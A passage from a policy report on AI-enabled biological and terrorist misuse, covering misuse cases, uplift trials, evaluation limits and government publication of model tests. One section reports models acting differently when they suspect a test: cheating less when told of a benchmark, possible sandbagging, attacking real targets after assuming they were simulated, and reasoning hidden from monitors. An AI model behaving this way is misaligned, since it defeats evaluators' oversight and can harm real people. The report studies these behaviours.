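A trial with experts would need a different design. If 90% of specialists can complete a task without AI, even perfect advice could make success only 1.11 times as likely. Researchers would have to measure how quickly the specialists finish, set much harder projects, or recruit scientists from neighbouring fields who still have something to learn. Specialists' time is expensive, and a project that challenges a professional virologist is harder to make harmless than a beginner's exercise. AISI wrote in December 2025 that it planned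 to measure how much AI helps "a range of users" with complex scientific tasks.

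## What is known of real attempts at misuse

Tests and trials measure what a model could do for an attacker. To learn whether attackers are trying to use models, governments depend on investigations and on what AI companies notice on their own services. Publicly known cases include people who used AI to prepare violence by conventional means, and scientists who used it for biological research of uncertain purpose. None appears to involve anyone using AI to make a working biological weapon.

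### What MI5 has seen

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, gave his annual speech on 13 October 2026. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that MI5 has caught potential attackers trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. McCallum's greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. According to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), he added that this potential had not yet been realised. He also warned that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments did not put effective guardrails around the technology.

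If MI5 has a suspect's messages or devices, it can be fairly sure that the suspect tried to use AI, but it is harder to establish whether the AI improved the plan. The absence of an AI-assisted biological weapon is also hard to interpret. Perhaps no terrorist has seriously tried to make one, or some have tried and given up early, or MI5 has missed an attempt.

MI5 still sees far more than outside researchers do, and it has no AI product to sell. But it can't publish most of its evidence, and public warnings help it make the case for new work. In the same speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which will try to "separate the bluster from the realities" (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*).

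### Assessments by other official bodies

Other official bodies have mostly written about propaganda. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* describes an example the US Department of Homeland Security highlighted in 2025. After the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue, supporters of the Islamic State group made a news broadcast with an AI-generated presenter in a helmet and combat fatigues. Europol's 2025 report on terrorism in the EU and the UN experts who monitor Islamic State and al-Qaeda have also described extremists using generative AI for propaganda.

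These examples show that terrorists' supporters are quick to adopt AI, but making a convincing video requires none of the materials or practical skills needed to make a weapon. The 2025 assessments are also too old to be much of a guide to current models.

In late 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which would require Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist groups are using generative AI, including for CBRN weapons. It would not require anyone to test a model. The House sent the bill to the Senate, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

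### Attacks and weapons outside biology

A few criminal investigations have produced more specific evidence. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the model had given him publicly available information along with warnings. The FBI thought the explosion was probably a suicide rather than terrorism. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. The FBI called the bombing terrorism and said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

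Both men consulted a chatbot before causing an explosion, but this doesn't establish uplift, because they might have managed with books and websites, as other bombers have. The cases are better evidence that people preparing violence now use AI as they would a search engine.

The most elaborate public example comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes six cases in which people used its Claude models for work related to conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. Volz notes in *Anthropic says it blocked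 possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context points clearly to the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia.

Unlike a lone extremist, the Yemeni group was an armed movement that already had expertise and hardware, including its own rockets, but it lacked programmers. Current models can fill that kind of gap, so the case supports the view that AI helps most when a group lacks only one thing it needs.

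### Why there are so few published tests for terrorism

Governments have published very little about testing models on terrorism outside biology and chemistry. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has no score for planning a conventional attack. CAISI's remit under the AI Action Plan includes explosives, but the centre does not appear to have published any results on them. Both may have done classified work on the subject. Anthropic has developed tests of whether models can locate people from fragments of information and whether they can help develop conventional weapons. It reports that models are improving consistently on both.

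Secrecy is only part of the explanation. Many terrorist attacks involve a knife or a vehicle and require hardly any technical knowledge, so a model's score on a difficult science test has little bearing on whether they happen.

The help a terrorist wants may also look ordinary. Someone who asks when a museum closes and which entrance is busiest could be a tourist or could be choosing a target. A model ought to answer that question, so a tester would learn nothing from a correct answer. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods, whose requests for quotes and tender documents each seemed mundane. The requests were worrying because of who was asking and why, which a capability evaluation can't investigate because it has no real user.

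A chatbot can also contribute to violence without supplying any useful information. In 2021 a man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion that encouraged him. A test of scientific or planning ability would not have detected that danger.

Governments assess terrorist use of AI mainly through arrests, seized devices, informants and reports from companies. Intelligence officers can consider a harmless-looking question alongside what else they know about the person who asked it.

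### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological work that could support weapons development. The report as a whole covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no private company that had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

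The company withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the people. All the users were working scientists, and the company wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Three of the cases involved viruses and two involved toxins.

| Case | What Anthropic learned about the work | What help the user got |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for research at a military institute | Claude's filters blocked the original requests, but it later helped edit research documents |
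| 2 | Weeks of study planning by a researcher at a credible institution | Mostly clerical help with data, ideas and study design, from Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A grant application for a state-associated laboratory | A complete draft in about an hour |
| 4 | A state-supported project with a medical aim | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |
| 5 | Several projects under a national research programme | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |

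An automated filter exposed the first case in May 2026 when it blocked a request for help with the grant application. The project appeared to be run by civilian researchers, but the application gave a military institute as its location. Anthropic investigated further and found an unauthorised service that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. In the third case, the user was one of more than a dozen customers of a reseller, whose logins Anthropic traced to a group of accounts it had already banned. In the last two cases, the users revealed the link to state programmes in what they shared with Claude.

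Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case it also worked with partners to shut down the networks behind the service, and told government authorities and other affected AI companies. The service's operator was back within days. Some of the biological requests then went to other companies' models, where Anthropic could not see the answers.

The headline on Volz's article, which The New York Times first published, refers to efforts that Anthropic "blocked". That word fits the start of the first case much better than it fits the last two cases. Anthropic says it designed its filters to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. Professional research on new toxins with possible medical uses fell outside that purpose, so the filters let most of it through. The company concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological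 capabilities only to vetted users.

The five cases are mixed evidence about safeguards. Anthropic thinks its filters pushed the user in the second case onto weaker models, which greatly limited the help available. None of the five involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. But in the third case a strong model, Claude Opus 5, drafted an entire research proposal, including the hypothesis and experimental design, for someone who should not have had access to it.

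### Weapons work or ordinary science

Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely evade the company's access controls, but not as evidence of imminent biological threats with uplift from Claude (quoted in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

Two outside experts who reviewed the report before publication were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to make pathogens. Both went further than the published facts, which do not establish that any user was developing a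 weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the research in the first case "was meant to be weaponised".

The scientists, too, may not have known whether their work served a weapons programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An investigator who read all of a scientist's messages and correctly judged that the scientist meant no harm could still be wrong about the programme's purpose.

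The users' secrecy is also weak evidence of bad intent, because a scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable has to hide their location to use it, even to study a vaccine. One stronger sign is that the researcher in the fifth case asked Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins and toxins vague in official progress reports, though even that could reflect ordinary caution about unpublished results.

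Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

Most of the users flagged by almost any search of this kind will be innocent, because honest biologists far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a million people use a model for biology and 100 of them mean harm. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would flag 90 dangerous people and 9,999 innocent ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be dangerous. Investigators can narrow the list by looking at affiliations and patterns of behaviour, as Anthropic did, but a count of flagged users is very weak evidence of how many would-be attackers there are.

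### Who is missing from the record

These cases have an advantage over tests with volunteers, who may behave differently from real users. Here, users chose their own goals, worked on real projects and kept coming back when a model refused. The cases also show that scientists in state programmes will go to some trouble to get American frontier models.

These cases are a poor sample of misuse in general, however. Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases, and its 30-day review looked only at institutions in adversarial states. Several of the bans were for breaking rules on location, which a lone extremist in a country where Claude is available would not have broken. The company can examine only the conversations it keeps from its own service, so it cannot see someone running an open-weight model at home. It acknowledges that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be unsophisticated,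 so the easiest users to catch are probably the least capable.

Anthropic also has an interest in publishing these cases, because catching dangerous users makes its safeguards look valuable and the cases support its argument for restricting advanced biological capabilities to vetted customers. But it volunteered that its filters had largely let two of the projects proceed and that a banned operator had returned within days. Including these facts, which a company concerned only with its reputation would have left out, makes the rest of the account somewhat more credible.

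None of Anthropic's five cases involves a known terrorist. MI5's cases involve potential terrorists, but McCallum described reconnaissance and attack planning, and raised biology as a possible future threat. Neither record contains an example of terrorists using AI for advanced biology, so together they don't show that this is happening. Anthropic's cases are more relevant to the danger from state programmes.

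### Why past attacks are a poor guide

To estimate the chance of a rare event, analysts usually start from its base rate, or how often it has happened before. There are very few cases of biological terrorism to count. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant food and made 751 people ill. In 2001, someone posted letters containing a biological agent to politicians and journalists in the United States, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a government laboratory. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, although it had money and trained scientists. It then killed people in the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon.

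An analyst who counts the Oregon and letter attacks as the only two successes in the 50 years to 2025 would estimate an average of one every 25 years. If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one every 7 years to one every 200 years. Including small poisonings or failed plots would raise the estimate, while requiring at least 100 deaths would leave no attacks to count.

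It is even harder to tell whether AI has changed the rate. If AI had doubled the rate at the start of 2023, from one attack every 25 years to one every 12.5, the chance of three years without an attack would have fallen only from 89% to 79%. The lack of an AI-assisted biological attack so far therefore gives governments little reassurance.

Attempts are more common than successful attacks, so counting them could reveal a trend sooner. But the number of known attempts also rises when police look harder or companies report more, and governments keep some attempts secret. Anthropic's five cases came from the first disclosure of its kind, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with.

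Without a usable base rate, officials rely heavily on expert judgement. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, published in September 2026. Of the more than 100 specialists in national security who took part, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. That figure combines experts who think the risk has already risen with those who only expect it to rise soon. The experts saw the main threat as AI lowering barriers for less-skilled groups and states, but the users in all five of Anthropic's biological cases were trained scientists.

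## How far test results carry over to real risk

Governments depend heavily on test results because there are few known cases to learn from. But a score can be an inaccurate measure of how much a model would help an attacker, for reasons that affect every kind of test and have little to do with biology.

### What testers draw out of a model

A test shows only what the testers get the model to do. That depends on elicitation, which includes the wording of the instructions, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts and the computing power it may use. AISI warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model could solve more tasks with more engineering, and that a bug in the test can make a capable agent fail. Its staff therefore increasingly read the records of what agents did, as well as counting successes.

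AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares how frontier models performed on the same tasks with small and large computing allowances, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Raising the allowance from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The researchers estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a person up to roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that limit rose to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from a larger allowance than older ones, so a tester who keeps the allowance fixed will underestimate both the latest models and the speed of progress.

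These results come mainly from cybersecurity, software and mathematics, and none comes from biology. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing allowance. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Biology includes both situations. An agent that operates a biological AI tool gets error messages and can try again, so the cybersecurity result may well apply to it. A model that advises someone on a failed experiment gets no feedback on whether the advice worked, which is closer to the healthcare case.

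Repeated attempts are more useful when the answers can be checked quickly. A model that gets a hard problem right in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 20 independent attempts. A programmer can run all 20 answers and keep one that works, but a person with 20 laboratory plans would have to try them out by hand, which could take weeks for each.

Skilled testers can also get more out of a model than an attacker would. In the computer-based trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. A score from a well-resourced test is therefore closer to the most help a model could give than to the help a typical novice would get. A low score from a poorly resourced test is weak evidence of either. AISI's remedy is to increase testing resources until results stop improving, but it does not appear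 to have published a curve showing this for biology.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often in staged situations where it has a chance to misbehave. The figure does not cover tests of biological knowledge, and the model may have considered the possibility without concluding that it was true or acting on it.

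Most biology question tests are obviously tests, because a list of statements to mark as right or wrong looks nothing like an ordinary user's request. Recognizing a test does no harm by itself, since students also know when they are sitting an exam. For this awareness to make a score understate the real risk, the model would have to hold back because it suspected a test, its wrong answers would have to pass for ignorance, and it would have to give real users the help it withheld from testers. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging" and reports that awareness makes it possible in some cases.

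Sandbagging would matter most for a model that scored just below a level of concern. The strongest models already beat experts on most written biology tests, so any sandbagging has not been enough to make them look harmless. A sudden fall in scores between generations would be a reason to suspect sandbagging, but it could have an innocent cause. For example, SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* attributes some newer models' lower scores to added safeguards, which make them refuse risky biology tasks.

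Safeguard tests are more exposed to the problem because they are meant to predict how a model would treat a real attacker. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its safeguards would look stronger than they are. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports an effect of this kind outside biology. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that made cheating easy, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it "very tentative", but it is direct evidence that telling a current model about a test can change its behaviour.

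Developers have published more about how often models are aware of being tested than about how much that awareness changes their behavior. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during its own audits, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The 43% figure does not contradict AISI's 96%, because a model can think about a test without this affecting its decisions. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the affected choices changed.

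Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident in which agents in an AISI cyber test targeted real people. They found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. A model that believed nothing was at stake might likewise answer a hazardous biology question more freely in a test than it would for a real user, which would make its safeguards look weaker than they are.

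Testers often detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also suspect a test without writing that down.

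No public study appears to show a frontier model deliberately underperforming on a biological test without being told to. Testers could look for this by repeating peralice's comparison with biology questions and adding the line about testing to half of the attempts.

### The version that people use

A developer often keeps changing a model while outsiders test it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of one model that differed only in their safeguards. SecureBio got access on 26 October, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. One early version rarely refused a set of hazardous requests when OpenAI's separate biological filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full public safeguards had refused them throughout.

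In this case the result went out of date because the test worked as intended. Changes after release are harder for a government to follow. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts, ranging from harmless biology to the most dangerous topics, and measures which ones a model will answer. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular runs on models already in public use. Most results were stable between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. That change probably helped honest biologists. A government that tested the model only before launch would miss it, and would also miss a change that loosened refusals on dangerous topics.

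People can also make an unchanged model more capable by connecting it to new software. A test of a model with web search does not show what the model could do a year later with biological AI tools and better programming tools. A high capability score still matters when the public version has safeguards, because AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested.

### Open-weight models and filtered training data

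Open-weight models in use can differ most from the versions that were tested, because anyone can modify them. These models are also getting closer to the frontier. The AI Security Institute found that they were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

There is no equally careful public estimate for biology. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) informally compared several models by having an expert grade their answers to one harmless question about preparing patients' samples for analysis. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 85%, Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question and one judge can't establish a ranking, but the example shows how a closed model's refusals can make an open-weight model more useful, even for ordinary research.

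Because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering material on hazardous subjects from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported that language models trained on filtered text withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, far more than models whose developers had added protections afterwards.

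Staff from AISI and SecureBio worked with academics to test the same safeguard on biological AI tools. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with and without viral proteins. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting the properties of those proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. The effect was greater in larger models. But further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, using only modest computing resources. Larger models took more computing to restore, although the largest in the study was much smaller than a frontier language model.

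The two studies conflict less than they seem to. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering worked better than weaker safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues studied the cost of undoing filtering, and they estimate that the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also be cheap to reverse for someone with suitable data and the necessary skill. That skill may be getting easier to acquire. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it when the missing data is public.

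A test on release day therefore measures a filtered open-weight model when it is least capable. This matters for release decisions because, as AISI notes, developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's parameters. Filtering still gives some protection against people who lack the data or skill to retrain a model, but a government can't treat the release-day score as permanent.

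### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Models outscore experts on most written biology tests, but laboratory trials with novices have found small or uncertain gains from using AI, and investigators know of few attempts to use it for biological harm. These findings involve different models and different people. The highest test scores come from models released in 2026, while the largest laboratory trial gave novices models from mid-2025. The users in Anthropic's five biological cases were trained scientists, and no public laboratory trial appears to have compared how trained scientists perform with and without AI.

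Some of the apparent conflict may therefore come from timing. The rest is about whether good advice can make up for a lack of practical skill, and the evidence on that supports two very different readings.

### The argument that danger is near

SecureBio argues that biology will follow the same course as cybersecurity, where governments were unprepared for Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 despite specialists' warnings for years that models were approaching dangerous hacking ability. SecureBio's index, which combines several biology benchmarks, has risen over successive generations of models even though refusals lower a model's score. In SecureBio's view, models now offer cheap, widely available expert judgement on tasks that used to require years of training.

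This argument is stronger because the laboratory evidence is dated. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than those in the Active Site trial, so novices who failed in 2025 might succeed now. Machines could also take over some of the manual work. Turner describes an exploratory test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. The test was entirely simulated, but a model that could run real equipment would make manual skill less important for anyone with access to an automated laboratory.

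*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with stronger biological safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it reflects gaps in the evidence as well as the models' abilities.

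The comparison with hacking is weakest on the point in dispute, because a model can break into a computer using software alone, while SecureBio itself accepts that biological harm requires someone to obtain materials and do physical work. SecureBio also expects uplift to increase by degrees, with no single clear threshold. An index of computer-based tests can show that models are getting better at those tests, but not that obtaining materials or doing the physical work has become any easier.

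### The argument that physical skill still blocks it

The Active Site trial gave its participants better conditions than most attackers would have, yet very few finished the core tasks, with or without AI. The models in the trial included o3, which had already outscored most expert virologists on practical virology questions. If written knowledge had been the main obstacle, o3 should have made a visible difference. Trained people can fail too, as Aum Shinrikyo's scientists did.

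This is a strong argument about complete beginners, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their success rate. The trial also does not show whether they failed because their instructions were wrong or because they carried them out badly, since both lead to the same result. A better model would help much more with the first problem than with the second.

The argument is weaker for people who already have laboratory skill. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause harm, 20 of them have laboratory skill, and AI gives all 1,000 the knowledge they need. If 15 of the skilled people already had that knowledge, the number with both skill and knowledge rises from 15 to 20. If only one of them had it, the number rises from 1 to 20. The same model, with the same test scores, could therefore increase the danger by a third or multiply it by 20, depending on how many skilled people already had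 the knowledge.

Those who think hands-on skill is the barrier can reply that people usually learn biological theory and practice together, so few skilled people lack only the theory. That seems plausible for someone trained in the relevant speciality, but less so for a scientist from a neighbouring field, who may have good laboratory skills and know little about the particular organism. The disagreement is therefore partly over which attackers to worry about. The public evidence better supports the claim that a lack of skill would stop beginners using 2025 models than the claim that it would stop trained people using current ones.

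### What would tell the two readings apart

A laboratory trial with current models and harmless tasks would be much more informative than another record score on a question test, which would not settle the disagreement because both sides expect models' knowledge to keep improving. The trial would be especially informative if, besides a group using AI and a group using only the internet, it had a third group with correct instructions and a human expert to call. If the third group also failed, the obstacle would be physical skill, and better written advice from a model would be unlikely to help. If it did far better than the internet-only group, bad or missing advice would have been holding novices back, and the AI group's result would show how much of that gap current models have closed.

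Researchers could give the same tasks to scientists from neighbouring fields. If these scientists gained a lot and beginners gained little or nothing, that would mean the danger had grown mainly from people with some training, and that both readings were right, but about different attackers. Researchers would also need to record where people got stuck, because failures caused by wrong advice should become rarer as models improve, while failures of technique might persist until people practise more or machines do the work.

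Automation needs its own test in a real laboratory, because simulations leave out spilled samples, faulty equipment and cells that die for no obvious reason. If a model could repeatedly complete harmless experiments in an automated laboratory without help from a skilled person, the argument that a lack of manual skill limits the risk would be much weaker wherever outsiders could use such laboratories. Repeated failure on tasks that the same model had completed in simulation would support that argument.

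Police investigations could provide evidence unavailable from trials with volunteers. If police found untrained people who had got working results in a laboratory with a model's help, the skill barrier would be weaker than the 2025 trial suggests. If they found people who had sound AI-written plans but had given up during the laboratory work, that would be evidence that the skill barrier still existed. The police and intelligence services would probably know about either finding long before the public did, and they might never publish it.

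## What is published, and who can check it

Governments withhold much of what their model tests find. AISI and its US counterpart have tested dozens of models between them, but neither appears to have published a detailed biological evaluation of a named frontier model since 2024. Outsiders mostly see trends across unnamed models and can check only part of the work behind those trends.

### What Britain and the United States disclose

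The two institutes were more open at first. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published findings on each, including findings on biology. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that in these tests, Claude matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences when it could use software for analysing biological data. Because the institutes' reports named the models, other testers could compare the results with their own.

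Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted these two detailed evaluations, compared with 22 models that AISI had tested but not named. AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of 30 models. Its biology results likewise show how the best scores rose over time, but not the full results for each model.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is more open about hacking than about chemistry and biology. Its 2026 publications list includes cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its two posts on chemistry and biology that year are about safeguards and biological AI tools. A likely reason is that software companies can fix flaws once they know what models can exploit, while new vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop.

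Neither government publishes its biological test questions or classified findings, and neither appears to have published a score at which it would consider a model too dangerous. Unpublished results can still have an effect. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings inform its work with AI companies, national security partners and other governments. Developers sometimes mention government tests in the reports they release with new models, usually in a short summary without scores.

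CAISI's public evaluations have mainly covered Chinese models. Most of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026 remain unpublished.

### The halt to US publication

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The pause would last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed a week earlier. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The officials expected CAISI to continue testing models internally.

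Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the halt may also have reflected a dispute over who should lead. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, on 26 June. In the letter, which his office released, Budd supported the National Security Agency's role in testing but argued that open findings help other researchers. He also pointed out that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing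 Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presents the letter as a call to resume publication, but in the letter Budd asks for this only "to the extent possible", which would allow officials to withhold dangerous details.

In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt. He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and objected that its newer evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Neither politician mentioned biology in their letter. By August, Chris Fall had resigned as director after three months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

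### What has appeared since

The halt was only partial. CAISI released findings on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, and on 23 July it and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The assessment does not cover biology.

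Keeping these results secret would have protected little, because Kimi K3's developer planned to release its weights within days, after which anyone could test the model. Publishing them also gave defenders some warning. These reasons justify publication even though it seems inconsistent with the reported reason for the halt, since officials were worried about hacking as well as biological weapons. The same reasons would not justify publishing equally detailed results for a closed American model.

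The US centre has also published guidance on methods, including the November draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft covers how to measure uplift but does not report how much uplift any model provides.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has also published a test related to terrorism. It audits the government for Congress, so it does not take orders from the White House. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO found four leading chatbots supplied information for hypothetical attacks after initially refusing. This is evidence of weak safeguards but doesn't establish uplift.

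### The dispute over the centre's independence

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

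The Associated Press said in November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might change or play down findings, including those on biological weapons, to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's annual budget is about an eighth of AISI's.

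The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that the president had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked a council of science advisers for a report on AI risks.

The centre was never fully independent, because it has always belonged to a department run by a political appointee. The new arrangement raises a more specific concern, since Cairncross helped stop its public reports and would now also oversee some of its staff. There is no public evidence that the White House has altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change in an unpublished evaluation.

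### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

A detailed public evaluation could help an attacker choose a model. It might also reveal which parts of an attack specialists consider difficult and which parts a model can help with. The danger is greater for an open-weight model because its developer can't revoke the attacker's access.

Secrecy also allows testers to use classified knowledge. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to bring such information into tests of national security risks. Intelligence agencies would be less willing to contribute if the tests became public. Published questions could also end up in a model's training data.

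Developers also have secrets to protect. Axios reported that the unpublished US framework for testing models was expected to include rules on intellectual property and nondisclosure. Without some confidentiality, a company might refuse to let officials test an unreleased model.

The main argument for publication is that outsiders can find mistakes. Ho and Berg could question Anthropic's biological threshold of 125% because the company had published enough numbers for them to work it out. If a government makes a similar mistake in a classified report, only a few people could notice it. Publication also helps governments that have no testing institute, and developers who could use the results to improve their safeguards.

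The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for the new classified cyber tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. The agency's tests may still be good, but Congress and the public have less evidence of that without published results.

The case for secrecy is strong for test questions and for results that identify a model's strengths at particular stages of an attack, but much weaker for overall scores. SecureBio already publishes biology scores for named frontier models, so anyone can get a good idea of which model scores highest on virology. A government that published comparable scores would reveal little more, and outsiders could check whether its results agreed with SecureBio's.

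### Publishing some of the evidence

Governments can describe how they test without publishing the questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on which CAISI sought comments, is meant to make such tests more valid, transparent and reproducible. AISI similarly used its harmless petunia task to show why its automated pass rates were unreliable.

Even basic details about a test can help. AISI's biology set has more than 280 questions, and the best model scored about 61% on it. If the questions are a fair sample of the subject, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions is at most

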